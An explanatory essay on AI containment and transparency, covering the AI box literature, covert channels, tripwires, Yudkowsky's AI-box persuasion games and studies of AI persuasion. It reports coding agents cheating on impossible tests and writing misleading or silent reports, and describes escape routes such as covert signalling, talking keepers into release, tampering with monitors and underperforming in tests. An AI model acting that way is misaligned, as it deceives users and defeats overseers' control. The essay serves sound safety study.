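# Containment and transparency as strategies for AI safety: the AI box and its critics

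## What are containment and transparency, and what is each meant to prevent?

Containment limits what an AI system can reach or affect, whatever its aims, to keep a faulty or hostile system from doing much damage. Transparency means that people can find out a system's workings, reasoning and limits. It is meant to let them notice a fault or hostility before they rely on the system, or at least before it does them much harm. Neither strategy assumes that the system has good aims, which is a large part of their appeal because nobody can currently check a model's aims directly.

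### Why a model's aims are hard to read

Programmers write ordinary software as explicit instructions, so when it misbehaves someone can usually find the line responsible. Modern AI developers instead train a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength (the "weights"). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes training in stages. Developers first feed the network an enormous quantity of text, images and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. They then refine the model, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs the developers want and penalises those they don't. The finished model is a very large collection of numbers that does useful things, but its inner workings "remain poorly understood".

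Developers also can't infer much about a model's motives from the reward it earns. One model might write good code because the user wants good code, while another writes it because passing the tests earned reward in training. As long as good code and passing tests coincide, the two models behave identically and training does not favor the first. If the second model's aim is one its developers did not intend, it is *misaligned*, and the developers may learn this only when the two goals require different behavior.

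Asking the model doesn't settle the matter either. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave seven models written dilemmas, each with an honest option and a shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, turned down the shortcut in all 200 of its dilemmas, but it cheated in 103 of 120 attempts at small programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. When the researchers added one sentence explaining which instruction took priority, and that the model should report the conflict, none of the seven models cheated in 280 further attempts. So the cheating may mostly reflect how a model resolves an ambiguous instruction, which makes it weaker evidence of bad character than it looks. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol's answers to the dilemmas did not predict the cheating.

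Such surprises can do more harm when the model can act. An *agent* is an AI system that uses tools to take actions over many steps, whereas a plain chatbot only replies with text. Developers build an agent by surrounding a model with software that gives it a memory, a web browser, a file system or a whole computer. The model then plans, acts, looks at the result and acts again. An agent can run programs, change files and buy things. It can do much of this before anyone checks, which is why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats unreliable agents as riskier than unreliable chatbots.

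### What counts as containment

In the older literature, the standard picture of containment is the *AI box*, a confined environment from which a system can communicate only through a restricted channel. A person called the *gatekeeper* talks with the system through this channel and can release it. *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a reference entry by Bloom and Multicore on the Alignment Forum (a website for AI safety research), names two challenges, which are to stop the system from acting on the world and to stop it from talking someone into letting it out.

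Engineers have more ordinary methods of containment. A *sandbox* is a restricted computing environment in which a program runs without access to the systems around it. An *air gap* is the physical absence of any network connection between a computer and the outside. A designer can also restrict the kind of output a system produces, as with an *oracle*, an AI system that can only answer questions.

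In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) use "confinement" for restrictions built into the AI's own hardware or software, and "containment" for the wider class of measures that keep an AI from gaining a decisive advantage over humanity, including the use of other AIs to police it. Most people use containment, confinement and boxing as synonyms.

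The more useful thing in their paper is a diagram of how a catastrophe could come about from a *superintelligence*, a system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Six conditions must all hold:

- superintelligence of this kind is possible;
- someone builds the system that grows into one;
- containment fails;
- human attempts to make its goals safe fail;
- the system does not make its own goals safe;
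- nothing deters it.

Since the conditions are joined by "and", blocking any one of them is enough. The diagram therefore shows containment and safe goals as separate lines of defence, and containment could in principle hold even if the work on goals went badly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar distinction between controlling a system's capabilities and selecting its motives. The diagram probably makes the two defences look more independent than they are, because a very capable system with bad goals is also the most likely cause of a containment failure. Barrett and Baum also caution that confinement does not necessarily increase safety. Some researchers have argued that connecting an AI to the world could be safer in certain circumstances.

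Practitioners today are usually trying to prevent smaller accidents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, recommends sandboxing agents "so mistakes stay contained". Its companion report on agents lists ten principles, of which the first is "least privilege" (an agent gets only the access its task requires) and the ninth is legibility.

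### Three things called transparency

People use the word "transparency" for at least three things, and arguments about AI safety often slide between them.

In one sense, a system is transparent if people can inspect what goes on inside it. *Interpretability* is the study of a model's internal computations to learn what it represents and why it acts as it does. Many current models also write out a *chain of thought*, the text in which a model reasons before it answers or acts. A person or another program can read this text, so it is easier to inspect than the internal computations. *Monitorability* is how reliably an observer can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

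Transparency can also mean *candour*, a system's accurate reporting of its own uncertainty, limits and faults, whether volunteered or given when asked. One part of candour, *calibration*, can be measured fairly cleanly. A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. A system can be open to inspection without being candid, and vice versa. For example, a model might reason legibly and then write a misleading summary, or write an honest summary of work whose internal causes nobody can trace.

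In the remaining sense, "transparency" means that developers disclose how they train, test, safeguard and deploy their models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the public and policymakers know little about this for most advanced models, and least of all for models that companies use only internally, though it grants that trade secrets sometimes justify withholding information. Disclosure matters a great deal for regulation, and outsiders depend on it for most of what they know about any model. But it is a separate property, because a company could publish everything it knows about a model that it does not understand. Transparency as a counterpart to containment means the first two senses: legible internals and reasoning, and candid self-report.

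### A coding agent that could cheat

A small example shows what each approach does. An agent in a sandbox has to write a function that should pass a set of tests, but one of the tests is wrong.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses this situation to measure cheating. It takes existing programming tasks and alters the tests to contradict the written specification. For instance, the specification might require a function that recognises prime numbers, while one test requires it to classify 7 as not prime. No correct function can pass, so any agent that passes has cheated. The agent may, for instance, have edited the test or written a correct function with a deliberate exception for 7.

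Ozer and Nti built their 20 programming tasks on the same principle. Each task came with five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. They instructed the agent to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, and told it that the task would count as accepted when all tests passed. An honest agent leaves the bad test failing and reports it. Two Claude models made by Anthropic did this in almost all of their 240 attempts and never cheated. The other five models cheated in 467 of their 600 attempts.

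The agents' code ran in disposable containers without a network connection, and the researchers kept the log of every action outside the containers. An agent therefore could not fetch a solution from the internet, touch another machine or rewrite the log. A builder can also put barriers inside the box. When Zhong and colleagues made the test files read-only, agents could no longer succeed by editing them, but some still wrote functions that fitted the bad test. Hiding the tests altogether brought successful cheating close to zero but worsened performance on ordinary tasks. Those models dated from 2025, but later models have used the same loophole. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and Moonshot's Kimi K3 never edited a test file, but all three cheated through the function itself.

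No sandbox can catch that, because the function is the output the agent was asked to produce and has to be let out. Tests don't help either. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) observes that, for programming tasks in general, tests can establish that code passes them but not that the agent arrived at it legitimately.

Reading the agent's reasoning is far more informative here. Ozer and Nti had two language models judge all 467 cheating episodes, and in 97% of them both judges found that the agent had recognised in its reasoning that the test conflicted with the specification. In 34% the agent called its own approach a hack or cheating, and in 35% it considered whether a grader or auditor would notice. One task asked for a conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but its test required 100°C to convert to 210°F instead of the correct 212°F. GPT-5.6 Sol considered one workaround and wrote in its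 reasoning that it "feels like cheating".

Reading an agent's reasoning also has limits. Two of the five providers return only a summary of it. Reading it can stop an action only if someone does so in time and has the power to intervene. And when an agent is honestly mistaken, a reader can catch the problem only by spotting the mistake itself.

An honest report reaches the person who needs it, because few users will read pages of reasoning for every task but most will read the paragraph at the end. In the temperature task, GPT-5.6 Sol told the user that its function "preserves the test suite's explicit 100°C calibration expectation" and that all five tests passed. Both statements are accurate in a narrow sense, but a user would have to be quite suspicious to work out from them that the function is wrong about the boiling point of water. Across the 467 episodes, the judges found that only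 30% of reports clearly explained the conflict, 55% explained it at least partially, and 22% described the code as if it followed the specification. The models differed enormously, with Kimi K3 explaining itself clearly in 70 of its 83 cheating episodes and Gemini 3.6 Flash in none of its 120. Ozer and Nti designed this part of the analysis after reading the transcripts, and no human checked the judges' coding, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, though the gap between 97% and 30% is too wide for that to matter much.

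Models also seem more likely to admit cheating when someone asks for a report. In the single-author preprint *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) ran three Claude models on impossible tasks from *ImpossibleBench*. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 180. It never cheated in Ozer and Nti's experiment, which used different tasks and instructions, so neither figure should be read as the model's general cheating rate. When Ghosh afterwards asked for a final report on what the model had changed and anything the user should know, all 55 cheats in the study were admitted. Without that request, Sonnet and the larger Opus model did not mention the cheating in any of 52 cases. Mostly they wrote no visible text at all, which is a different failing from lying but leaves a user who accepts the code no better off.

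Reports from real work look worse than these last results but better than the Gemini ones. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports that coding agents had written for developers and found that 37% contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the agent's own records. In a separate set of claims that users had challenged and agents had then retracted, the most common fault by far was overstated success. Much of this may not involve concealment. In one case, an agent edited a database set-up routine and told the user that the missing tables would now exist, but the routine was discarding every instruction it received. The agent discovered this only after the user complained, so greater candour would not have prevented the false report.

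Outright deception, in which an agent takes a shortcut and then says it completed the task, may be rarer. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) compared what 14 configurations of coding agents did with what they said, and most of them never did this in 12 runs each. Twelve runs are too few to rule out a rate of several per cent, and those tasks could be completed honestly. The result still suggests that agents behave near their worst when tasks are impossible.

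### The two questions in dispute

The coding example is an easy case. Its agents worked on toy problems with a few tools, and their cheating stayed within the task. They also wrote down what they were doing. An agent that wonders in its written reasoning whether the grader will catch it is not seriously trying to hide that reasoning from the grader. The disagreements about both strategies concern what happens when these conditions no longer hold.

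The dispute over containment is whether a barrier can hold against a system smarter than its builders, who can block only the routes they have thought of. Such a system might find a flaw in the software or persuade the gatekeeper to let it out. It might also pass information through a *covert channel*, a route that was not meant to carry information. Bloom and Multicore think it unlikely that anyone could box a system with general human-level intelligence in the long term, mainly because it might become a superintelligence and talk its way out. The question is no longer only about the distant future, because the agents that broke out of company test environments in 2026 were well short of superintelligence.

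The dispute over transparency is whether a view into a system stays accurate when the system has reason to mislead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for evaluations that still work when a model can tell that it is being tested. The 97% figure cannot settle the dispute, because it comes from agents whose cheating the researchers could confirm independently by running the code against the original tests. Without such a check, someone reading a model's reasoning could not tell whether the model had nothing to hide or had learned to keep its intentions out of that reasoning.

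## Where did the AI box come from, and why did researchers turn away from it?

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made one of the earliest detailed arguments about confining a superintelligence, and concluded that it would not work. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) was responding to the engineer Eric Drexler, who accepted that superhuman machines were coming and would be a threat, but thought people could confine them with rules or physical barriers, examine their output and use it safely. Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical", and defenders of containment were still responding to that claim in 2017.

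### The argument from speed

Vinge asks his readers to imagine being locked in a house with only a limited data link to their masters outside, who think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thought would take about 32 seconds of the masters' time. Vinge has "little doubt" that over a period of years the prisoner could devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally set the prisoner free.

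In Vinge's argument, the prisoner can escape through its masters, who want its advice and act on it, so the lock need not be faulty. The argument holds only if the prisoner wants to leave, the masters follow advice whose full effects they don't understand, and extra thinking time is enough to find such advice. The last condition seems the least secure, and Vinge partly undermines it himself. He calls a human-level mind running at high speed "weak superhumanity", and contrasts it with a "strong" kind that differs from us in more than speed. He doubts that a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years of dog time, would ever arrive at a human insight.

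Speed also gives the prisoner more time to plan but no more messages, because its masters answer at their own pace. If they send one question a day, the prisoner has about 2,700 years to compose each reply, but only one question a day from which to learn about its masters and one chance to influence them. So the argument seems strong when applied to a system that gives open-ended advice to people who follow it, and much weaker when applied to one that answers a few narrow questions.

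Drexler's other safeguard was to build rules into the machine's mind, like the laws in Isaac Asimov's robot stories. Vinge replied that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, and that human competition would favour the unrestricted one. His argument applies at least as well to boxes.

### The leakproof world

In 2009 the philosopher David Chalmers proposed a more ambitious box. Developers would create the AI inside a simulated world and let it live there, free to do as it liked without being able to act directly on ours. *the leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of his talk, lists four rules: create AI in simulated worlds, allow no "red pills", allow no external input, and go slow. (In the film *The Matrix*, a red pill lets people leave the simulation they live in.)

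Chalmers published the full argument in 2010 and concluded that a truly leakproof world would be either impossible to build or pointless. An AI is no use to people unless they can at least observe it, and observation carries information out of the simulation. The observers can also release the AI by connecting it to the internet or giving it a body, and many of its benefits may depend on their doing so. An AI that can talk to them can therefore try to persuade them to let it out instead of breaking out itself, for instance by describing the diseases it could cure and the people who will die while it waits. A superintelligence that had read human texts might not even need a conversation, because it could model human psychology and behave inside its own world in ways that lead its observers to release it.

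Chalmers therefore added a second condition: information must not leak in either. The designers would have to withhold facts about humanity and remove any quirks suggesting that the world was designed. He thought even this might fail, since a superintelligence could plan around the possibility that it had designers. By 2010 he had relaxed his rule against external input and advised only minimising it.

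Even if some information always gets out, it may not be enough to persuade anyone, and an observer who sees only a single yes or no will not hear about the cures. Researchers also disagree about how much information must leak in for an AI to learn about the world. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, report that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, speculated that a superintelligent mind could work out much about the world from very little data, while Dileep George, a co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, argued that learning takes a great deal of gradual observation. This disagreement hardly matters for current systems, because developers give up Chalmers's second condition when they train language models on enormous quantities of human writing.

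Chalmers still recommended virtual worlds for early systems. He expected that people could watch these worlds for at least an initial period without losing control, and thought this approach almost certainly safer than building AI in physical bodies. One disadvantage he listed was that simulating a world takes a lot of computing power, which would limit the AI's speed and capacity. But he added that this might not be a bad thing, because people could examine early systems without worrying about a runaway growth in their intelligence. If the systems turned out badly, their makers could leave them in isolation and slow the simulation down. He thought switching it off might be out of the question, because this would be a form of genocide if the systems were conscious. The simulation's speed also matters for Vinge's argument, because a machine thinks a million times faster than its keepers only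 if they choose to run it at that speed, although a slower machine is also less useful.

Chalmers's article drew 26 responses, according to *The Singularity*, his later reply to them. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy directly addressed the problem of leaks.

### How much may pass through the channel

In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) tried to turn the leakproof world into a defined problem that a security engineer could work on. He called it the AI confinement problem, after a problem Butler Lampson had described for ordinary programs in 1973. This brought covert channels into the discussion. IAI's *The AI containment problem*, a later restatement of Yampolskiy's case, gives the example of a system using a processor's cooling fan to send hidden signals in Morse code.

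Yampolskiy also classified levels of communication by how much information they share, which partly fills the gap in Chalmers's argument. At the strict end, the keepers receive answers to a small number of yes-or-no questions, and a secure procedure shuffles the answers before anyone sees them, so that the system has less chance of arranging them into a message. Twenty such answers carry at most 20 bits, less than three characters of ordinary computer text, which leaves the system little room to persuade anyone.

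He also proposed that people ask only "safe questions", ones that a human could answer without any help from the superintelligence. Suppose that chemists have a hundred candidate drugs and ask which to test first. They could have tested all hundred themselves, so a good answer saves them years, and they risk a failed trial if the answer is bad. But a hostile system would still be choosing among the hundred, and one of them might suit its purposes. The definition also excludes the questions for which people most need a superintelligence, those they could not answer without one even in principle.

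Another idea is to have unintelligent programs do all the supervising, with no option to release the AI. The AI can't flatter or bribe a simple program, but simple programs have bugs, and a capable system might find them before its keepers do. Yampolskiy thought long-term secure confinement unlikely and hoped his protocol would give researchers a little more time to find a permanent solution.

### Ways to box an oracle

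In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) analysed and criticised various ways of controlling a question-answering oracle. They judged that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. An oracle can affect the world through its answers. In a companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong warns that people remain vulnerable to traps and social engineering (manipulating people into giving access or doing something unsafe), and that they might become dependent on the oracle.

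The most obvious control is physical isolation, which keeps the oracle away from networks and machinery. Isolation also makes the oracle less useful, and it has no effect on what a person does after reading an answer. Babcock and colleagues point out that an air gap does not stop a system from falsifying a test, interfering with the equipment that monitors it or altering the hardware it runs on. Researchers in a perfectly sealed laboratory could therefore become convinced that a dangerous system was safe.

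Limiting an oracle's output to yes or no, or to a short list of choices, deals more directly with persuasion, but it also reduces transparency by removing the explanation. Someone who gets only a "yes" can't follow the oracle's reasoning and look for mistakes, so they have to check the answer by other means or take it on trust.

Developers could also reset the oracle to its starting state after each answer, so that it can't accumulate knowledge about its keepers or carry a plan from one conversation to the next. But the keepers still remember earlier answers, act on them and may repeat them in later questions. A fresh copy of the same system is also likely to reason much as the last one did. Resets would also make the oracle poorly suited to long projects.

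Simulated worlds have the difficulties Chalmers raised, along with a mathematical one. To rely on a simulated world to contain a superintelligence, its designers would want a proof that a full description of the simulation contains too little information to deduce anything significant about the world outside. Babcock and colleagues suspect that nobody may be able to produce such a proof.

Tripwires monitor a running system and shut it down when they detect signs of danger. A system with full control over its hardware might remove them or avoid setting them off. Developers may also ignore or disable a tripwire if they think it is raising false alarms.

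Since the methods have different weaknesses, it makes sense to combine them. An isolated oracle that gives short answers and forgets each conversation is less likely to escape than one under any single restriction. Even so, in all of these designs a person acts on what the oracle says, and more barriers around the machine don't change that.

### From restraining a system to shaping its aims

Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the oracle paper, placed boxing in a wider scheme in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He divided the ways to control a superintelligence into capability control and motivation selection. Capability control limits what the system can do. It includes boxing, tripwires, incentives to cooperate, and deliberately stunting the system's abilities. Motivation selection tries to determine what the system wants. Designers might write down explicit rules or goals, restrict the system's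 ambitions to a modest task, or have it work out what people would want on reflection. They might also start with a system whose motives are already acceptable and make it more intelligent. Chalmers had made a similar distinction between external and internal constraints.

Bostrom treated boxing as a temporary aid because it doesn't change the system's motives. As long as it holds, the box protects its owners from a hostile system, but they also get little use out of the system. Each time they loosen the restrictions to get more, they rely more on its motives. Unless they plan to keep it boxed forever, they will eventually need to know that its motives are good. Boxing is also likely to become less effective as the system gets smarter. Knowledge (XXG), a mirror of Wikipedia, describes boxing as "at best" an adjunct to motivation selection.

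If the box is temporary, the lasting problem is alignment, or making a system's aims match what people intend. Researchers concentrated on approaches such as value learning, in which the system learns and promotes what humans value, and corrigibility, in which the system helps its makers find and fix its faults, or at least doesn't resist. Even Yampolskiy and his co-authors, who kept designing containers, described these properties as more robust.

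Competition was another reason to turn away from boxing. A tightly boxed system is slower and less useful than an open one, so Vinge's point about rules applies, and a company that accepts the handicap may lose to one that doesn't. Even a perfect box would protect the world only from the system inside it. Everyone else who could build a superintelligence would also have to use a box, and keep using it even when competition gave them good reasons to stop. Alignment has part of this problem, since a careless competitor can skip that too, but developers could at least put an aligned system to use.

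I think these are good reasons not to rely on a box alone for superintelligence, but much weaker reasons to leave other systems unconfined. In informal discussion, though, a standard response to boxing proposals was that you can't box an AI that is smarter than you. That objection doesn't cover the systems that come before it.

### A container for tests

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy proposed a more limited use for the box. In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), they asked how developers could test an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a human at most cognitive tasks. Developers would want to test such a system before using it, but the test itself might be dangerous. In their 2017 paper, they agreed that containment is not a long-term solution, but defended it as a tool for developing value learning and corrigibility. Experience with software suggests that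 developers are very unlikely to get either right on the first try, so they need an environment where they can fail safely.

The 2017 paper asks a good deal of such a container:

- It has to protect the tests, the monitoring and the hardware from tampering, as well as keep the system in.
- It has to survive a flaw in any one part. The designers should therefore layer several dissimilar barriers, with detectors that notice when the system has broken through an inner one, so that people can shut it down before it reaches the next.
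- It has to keep sensitive information from the system, such as personal details about the researchers and details of the barriers and tripwires themselves.
- It has to allow for the staff, who may make mistakes under stress, fall for a trick or release the system on purpose for ideological reasons.
- It has to work with the tools that AI researchers already use. If it gets in their way too much, someone will disable an important protection to get the job done.
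- Independent experts have to be able to review it over a long period and end up confident in it.

The second requirement came from the security record of existing products. Every major sandboxing and virtualisation product the authors checked had had critical vulnerabilities discovered within the previous two years. (Virtualisation runs a simulated computer inside a real one.) They thought people could probably find and fix the flaws that are easy for humans to spot, but saw no reason to expect any of these products to contain something smarter than a human.

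The third requirement conflicts with the container's purpose. A system can't learn what people value without information about their preferences, and the same information would help it manipulate them. Babcock and colleagues hoped that some of this information might be enough for value learning but not for manipulation. They still expected value learning to make hiding information less effective, so containment would have to rely more on the other barriers.

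They also divided tripwires into two kinds. Technical tripwires monitor how a program runs and might fire if the system modifies its own code, while semantic tripwires monitor the content of the system's thoughts and might fire if it forms a plan to deceive its developers. In 2017 it seemed too early to design semantic tripwires because nobody knew what algorithms a future AGI would use. Developers can now attach one to a written chain of thought, which makes transparency part of containment, though the tripwire can be no more reliable than the reasoning it monitors.

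### What an imperfect box can still do

Earlier work on confinement had mostly assumed that the confined system would be superintelligent, so it treated any theoretically possible escape as likely. Babcock and colleagues kept this standard for what they called heavy containment. Their examples include the shuffled yes-or-no answers and putting the data centre in a very inaccessible place. They didn't expect developers racing each other to accept such handicaps, so they proposed two cheaper levels. Medium containment keeps costs within the same order of magnitude as ordinary development, and might include constant outside supervision that the developers test with drills. Light containment consists of convenient measures such as firewalls and software sandboxes. It probably wouldn't hold a superintelligence, but it reduces the risk from less powerful systems.

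Turchin (2021) makes a similar case for the box as one protection among several. He grants that confinement is seen as a low-quality solution but argues that it can still stop some treacherous AIs if developers use it as an additional measure. He models his approach on the safety engineering of nuclear power plants, where no single barrier has to be perfect. His levels of defence include designing the AI to fail safely and limiting its capabilities.

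This reply seems right to me about the system itself. Armstrong calls oracles "strictly safer" than general AIs, and it is hard to see how taking away a system's other ways of acting could make it more dangerous. But developers who trust a box may build something they would otherwise have left alone, or watch it less closely, which fits Barrett and Baum's caution that confinement doesn't necessarily increase safety.

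The defence also depends on knowing roughly how capable the system is. Light containment is meant partly for groups that don't yet have an AGI, to keep one from escaping before they notice they have built it. If a system improves gradually and its developers test it well, they can strengthen the container as they go. If it improves abruptly, or performs worse in tests than it could, they may still be relying on light containment when they need heavy containment.

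## Could a confined system talk its keepers into releasing it?

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to settle this question by offering to play the part of a boxed AI in a game. He had often argued with people who wanted to keep an AI boxed until it convinced them that it was safe. Yudkowsky thought that an AI well beyond human ability would convince them even if it was unsafe, however secure the box. They answered that they could always refuse to release it, and that they couldn't imagine anything it could say to change their minds.

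### The game and its results

In Yudkowsky's game, two people talk in a private text chat for at least two hours. One plays the AI, and the other plays a gatekeeper who has sole power to release it and may firmly resolve beforehand never to do so. If the gatekeeper doesn't release the AI, the AI player pays them a small sum. Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell for $10 in March 2002 and against David McFadzean for $20 that July, and both let him out.

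For those games the players had agreed on nothing except secrecy and the two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky wrote fuller rules after the second game, though he says he had already followed the ones for the AI player. The AI player may lie and manipulate, but may not offer the other player real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and willingly. Tricking them into typing the words that release it doesn't count, and neither does getting them to accept something that would let a real AI escape, such as a blueprint for a dangerous machine.

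The gatekeeper also has some handicaps. They can't leave early or consult anyone, and they have to accept the AI player's account of what happens in the story. If they demand a cure for cancer, the AI player can say that it has supplied one. But the gatekeeper doesn't have to be swayed by such claims. They can resist with good logic, bad logic or flat refusal, and can even step out of character.

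Neither player may reveal more than the outcome unless both agree. Yudkowsky's reason was that readers who knew what had persuaded the gatekeeper would decide it wouldn't have persuaded them.

Yudkowsky played three more games after people began offering him thousands of dollars if he could get out. He won the first and lost the other two, bringing the total to three releases in five games. He then stopped because he disliked what losing brought out in him.

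Justin Corwin played the AI in 26 games of his own. According to *AI boxing*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a site that hosted much of this discussion, many but not all of the gatekeepers released him. His games had no time limit, and he approached the gatekeepers, whereas Yudkowsky's gatekeepers had come to him.

Some later players found the AI's side much harder. A player called Tuxedage lost his first game as the AI in January 2013. He then reported in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* that he had won once as gatekeeper and once as the AI, the latter against a gatekeeper called SoundLogic. A reader named Alexei commented that it's "not that hard to say no". He played Tuxedage soon afterwards and held out for two and a half hours and about 13,000 words, although Tuxedage stood to win $750 for charity. Tuxedage lost another game at about the same time, leaving him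 with one win in four games as the AI.

Players have since published results on both sides. pinkgothic (2015), in *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*, reported a win as the AI, while *Gatekeeper victory AI box reflection* records a game in which the gatekeeper held out. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, a gatekeeper gave in with no money at stake. This player was already certain that a real superintelligence could get out, so the game didn't test the confident refusal that Yudkowsky wanted to challenge.

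### What the games can show

Yudkowsky secured release in three of five games, a rate of 60%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 95%. His results are therefore compatible with usually losing the game and with almost always winning it. Adding other people's games doesn't help much, because they used different rules and had AI players of different skill, and nobody knows how many games went unreported. Tuxedage thought that gatekeepers should win by default and that any exception was "a statistical anomaly", which is hard to reconcile with Corwin's results unless the two men played very different games or faced very different opponents.

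The players were also self-selected. Yudkowsky said he would play only people who advocated boxing and couldn't imagine how even a transhuman AI would persuade them. They were the right people to test that claim, but a poor sample of those who would guard a real system, because an employer could choose guards for stubbornness and train them. SoundLogic, by contrast, agreed to play partly out of curiosity about how the arguments would feel.

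Escape ought to have been harder in these games than it would be for a superintelligence, because a human always played the AI and had to obey a time limit and a ban on tricks. But a gatekeeper who gave in lost a few dollars and released nothing. One reader of Tuxedage's report noted that the value of letting out a fictional AI obviously doesn't compare with that of letting out an actual one. People who find a story moving may give it the ending it seems to call for, which says little about whether they would release a real AI. A human's success in two hours is evidence that a superintelligence would succeed in reality only if these differences roughly cancelled out or favoured the gatekeeper in the games. Outsiders can't judge whether they did, because the transcripts are secret.

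Yudkowsky could fairly reply that he never needed a release rate. In a July 2002 email, he explained that people kept telling him nothing could convince them if they didn't want to be convinced, and that the point of the game was "to show that they are wrong". A single release refutes that claim when the person who made it is the one who gave in. It should also make others less confident, since they too are relying on having tried and failed to think of an argument that would persuade them. In another email, he distinguished the experiment from role-playing, where both sides should have a fair chance. He wrote that if the AI's side had turned out to have no chance, that would have been a fair answer to the question.

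This seems right, but it establishes less than people sometimes assume. The releases show that some human persuaders can win over some determined people, but not that a skilled persuader can win over every keeper. Yudkowsky's two losses are evidence that at least one skilled persuader couldn't. He called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

pinkgothic's readers gave some support to his case for secrecy. One of them wrote that, if worried about an unfriendly AI, they would never do what the gatekeeper had done. The same reader still found the game a convincing picture of what would happen with a boxed AI.

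SoundLogic's change of mind may be more informative than any of the scores. When asked after the game whether releasing Tuxedage still seemed right, SoundLogic thought for a while and said no. SoundLogic described the earlier view as more like a phase than a momentary lapse, one that lasted quite a while before it passed. A real keeper might also regret a release only after the system was out.

### Persuasion under controlled conditions

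There is now much better evidence about AI persuasion, although it concerns different decisions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, talked by text with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured each persuader's effect against a control group that chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

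The human side had a good deal of help. The "selected laypeople" had qualified through a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues themselves and could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
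| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | About 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A median of about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours, with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

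The AI models shifted opinions by about 13 or 14 points. In the first two experiments, no individual human persuader had an estimated effect above the AI models' average. Among people who began by opposing the position, 48% of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Under those limits, the AI also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and the number of such claims closely predicted persuasiveness across the human and AI groups. Inaccurate claims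 were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people were almost entirely unable to tell which persuaders were making things up.

The fourth experiment involved real money, though very little. After a conversation about the charity Save the Children, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised donations by about 21 pence compared with the control group. Canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years fundraising for the same charity raised them by about 7 pence.

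### From opinions to a locked door

People risk nothing by changing their opinion about a policy, and many people in the experiments had probably never thought hard about the issue. A guard has already decided, has a job that depends on the decision, and knows that the system is trying to get out. An average shift of 14 points could still leave every guard firmly opposed to release. The donation result is closer to the guard's situation because people gave up something of their own, but they had much less of a duty to refuse a charity than a guard has to refuse to open the box.

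Other differences favour the machine. The AI models in these experiments argued mainly by supplying information, and they had a quarter of an hour with a stranger. A confined system might talk with its keepers every day for months and learn what matters to each of them. It could also tell them things that nobody outside the box can check, which is worrying if false claims persuade as well as true ones. *Artificial Influence* (2023) notes that AI systems don't tire, so they can continue a conversation for as long as the human chooses. This matters more during a night shift than in a 14-minute survey.

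A guard must also keep refusing day after day, so small chances of failure add up. If each day's conversation had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of ending in release, the chance of release within a year would be about 31%. A guard could hold out in a hundred AI-box games and still be too unreliable to contain a system permanently. No experiment has measured the daily chance for a real guard, and it might be far lower than one in a thousand.

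Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among those who answered about policy, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. These results are reassuring about elections, in which voters have time to reconsider, but less so about a box, because the guard only has to agree once to release the system.

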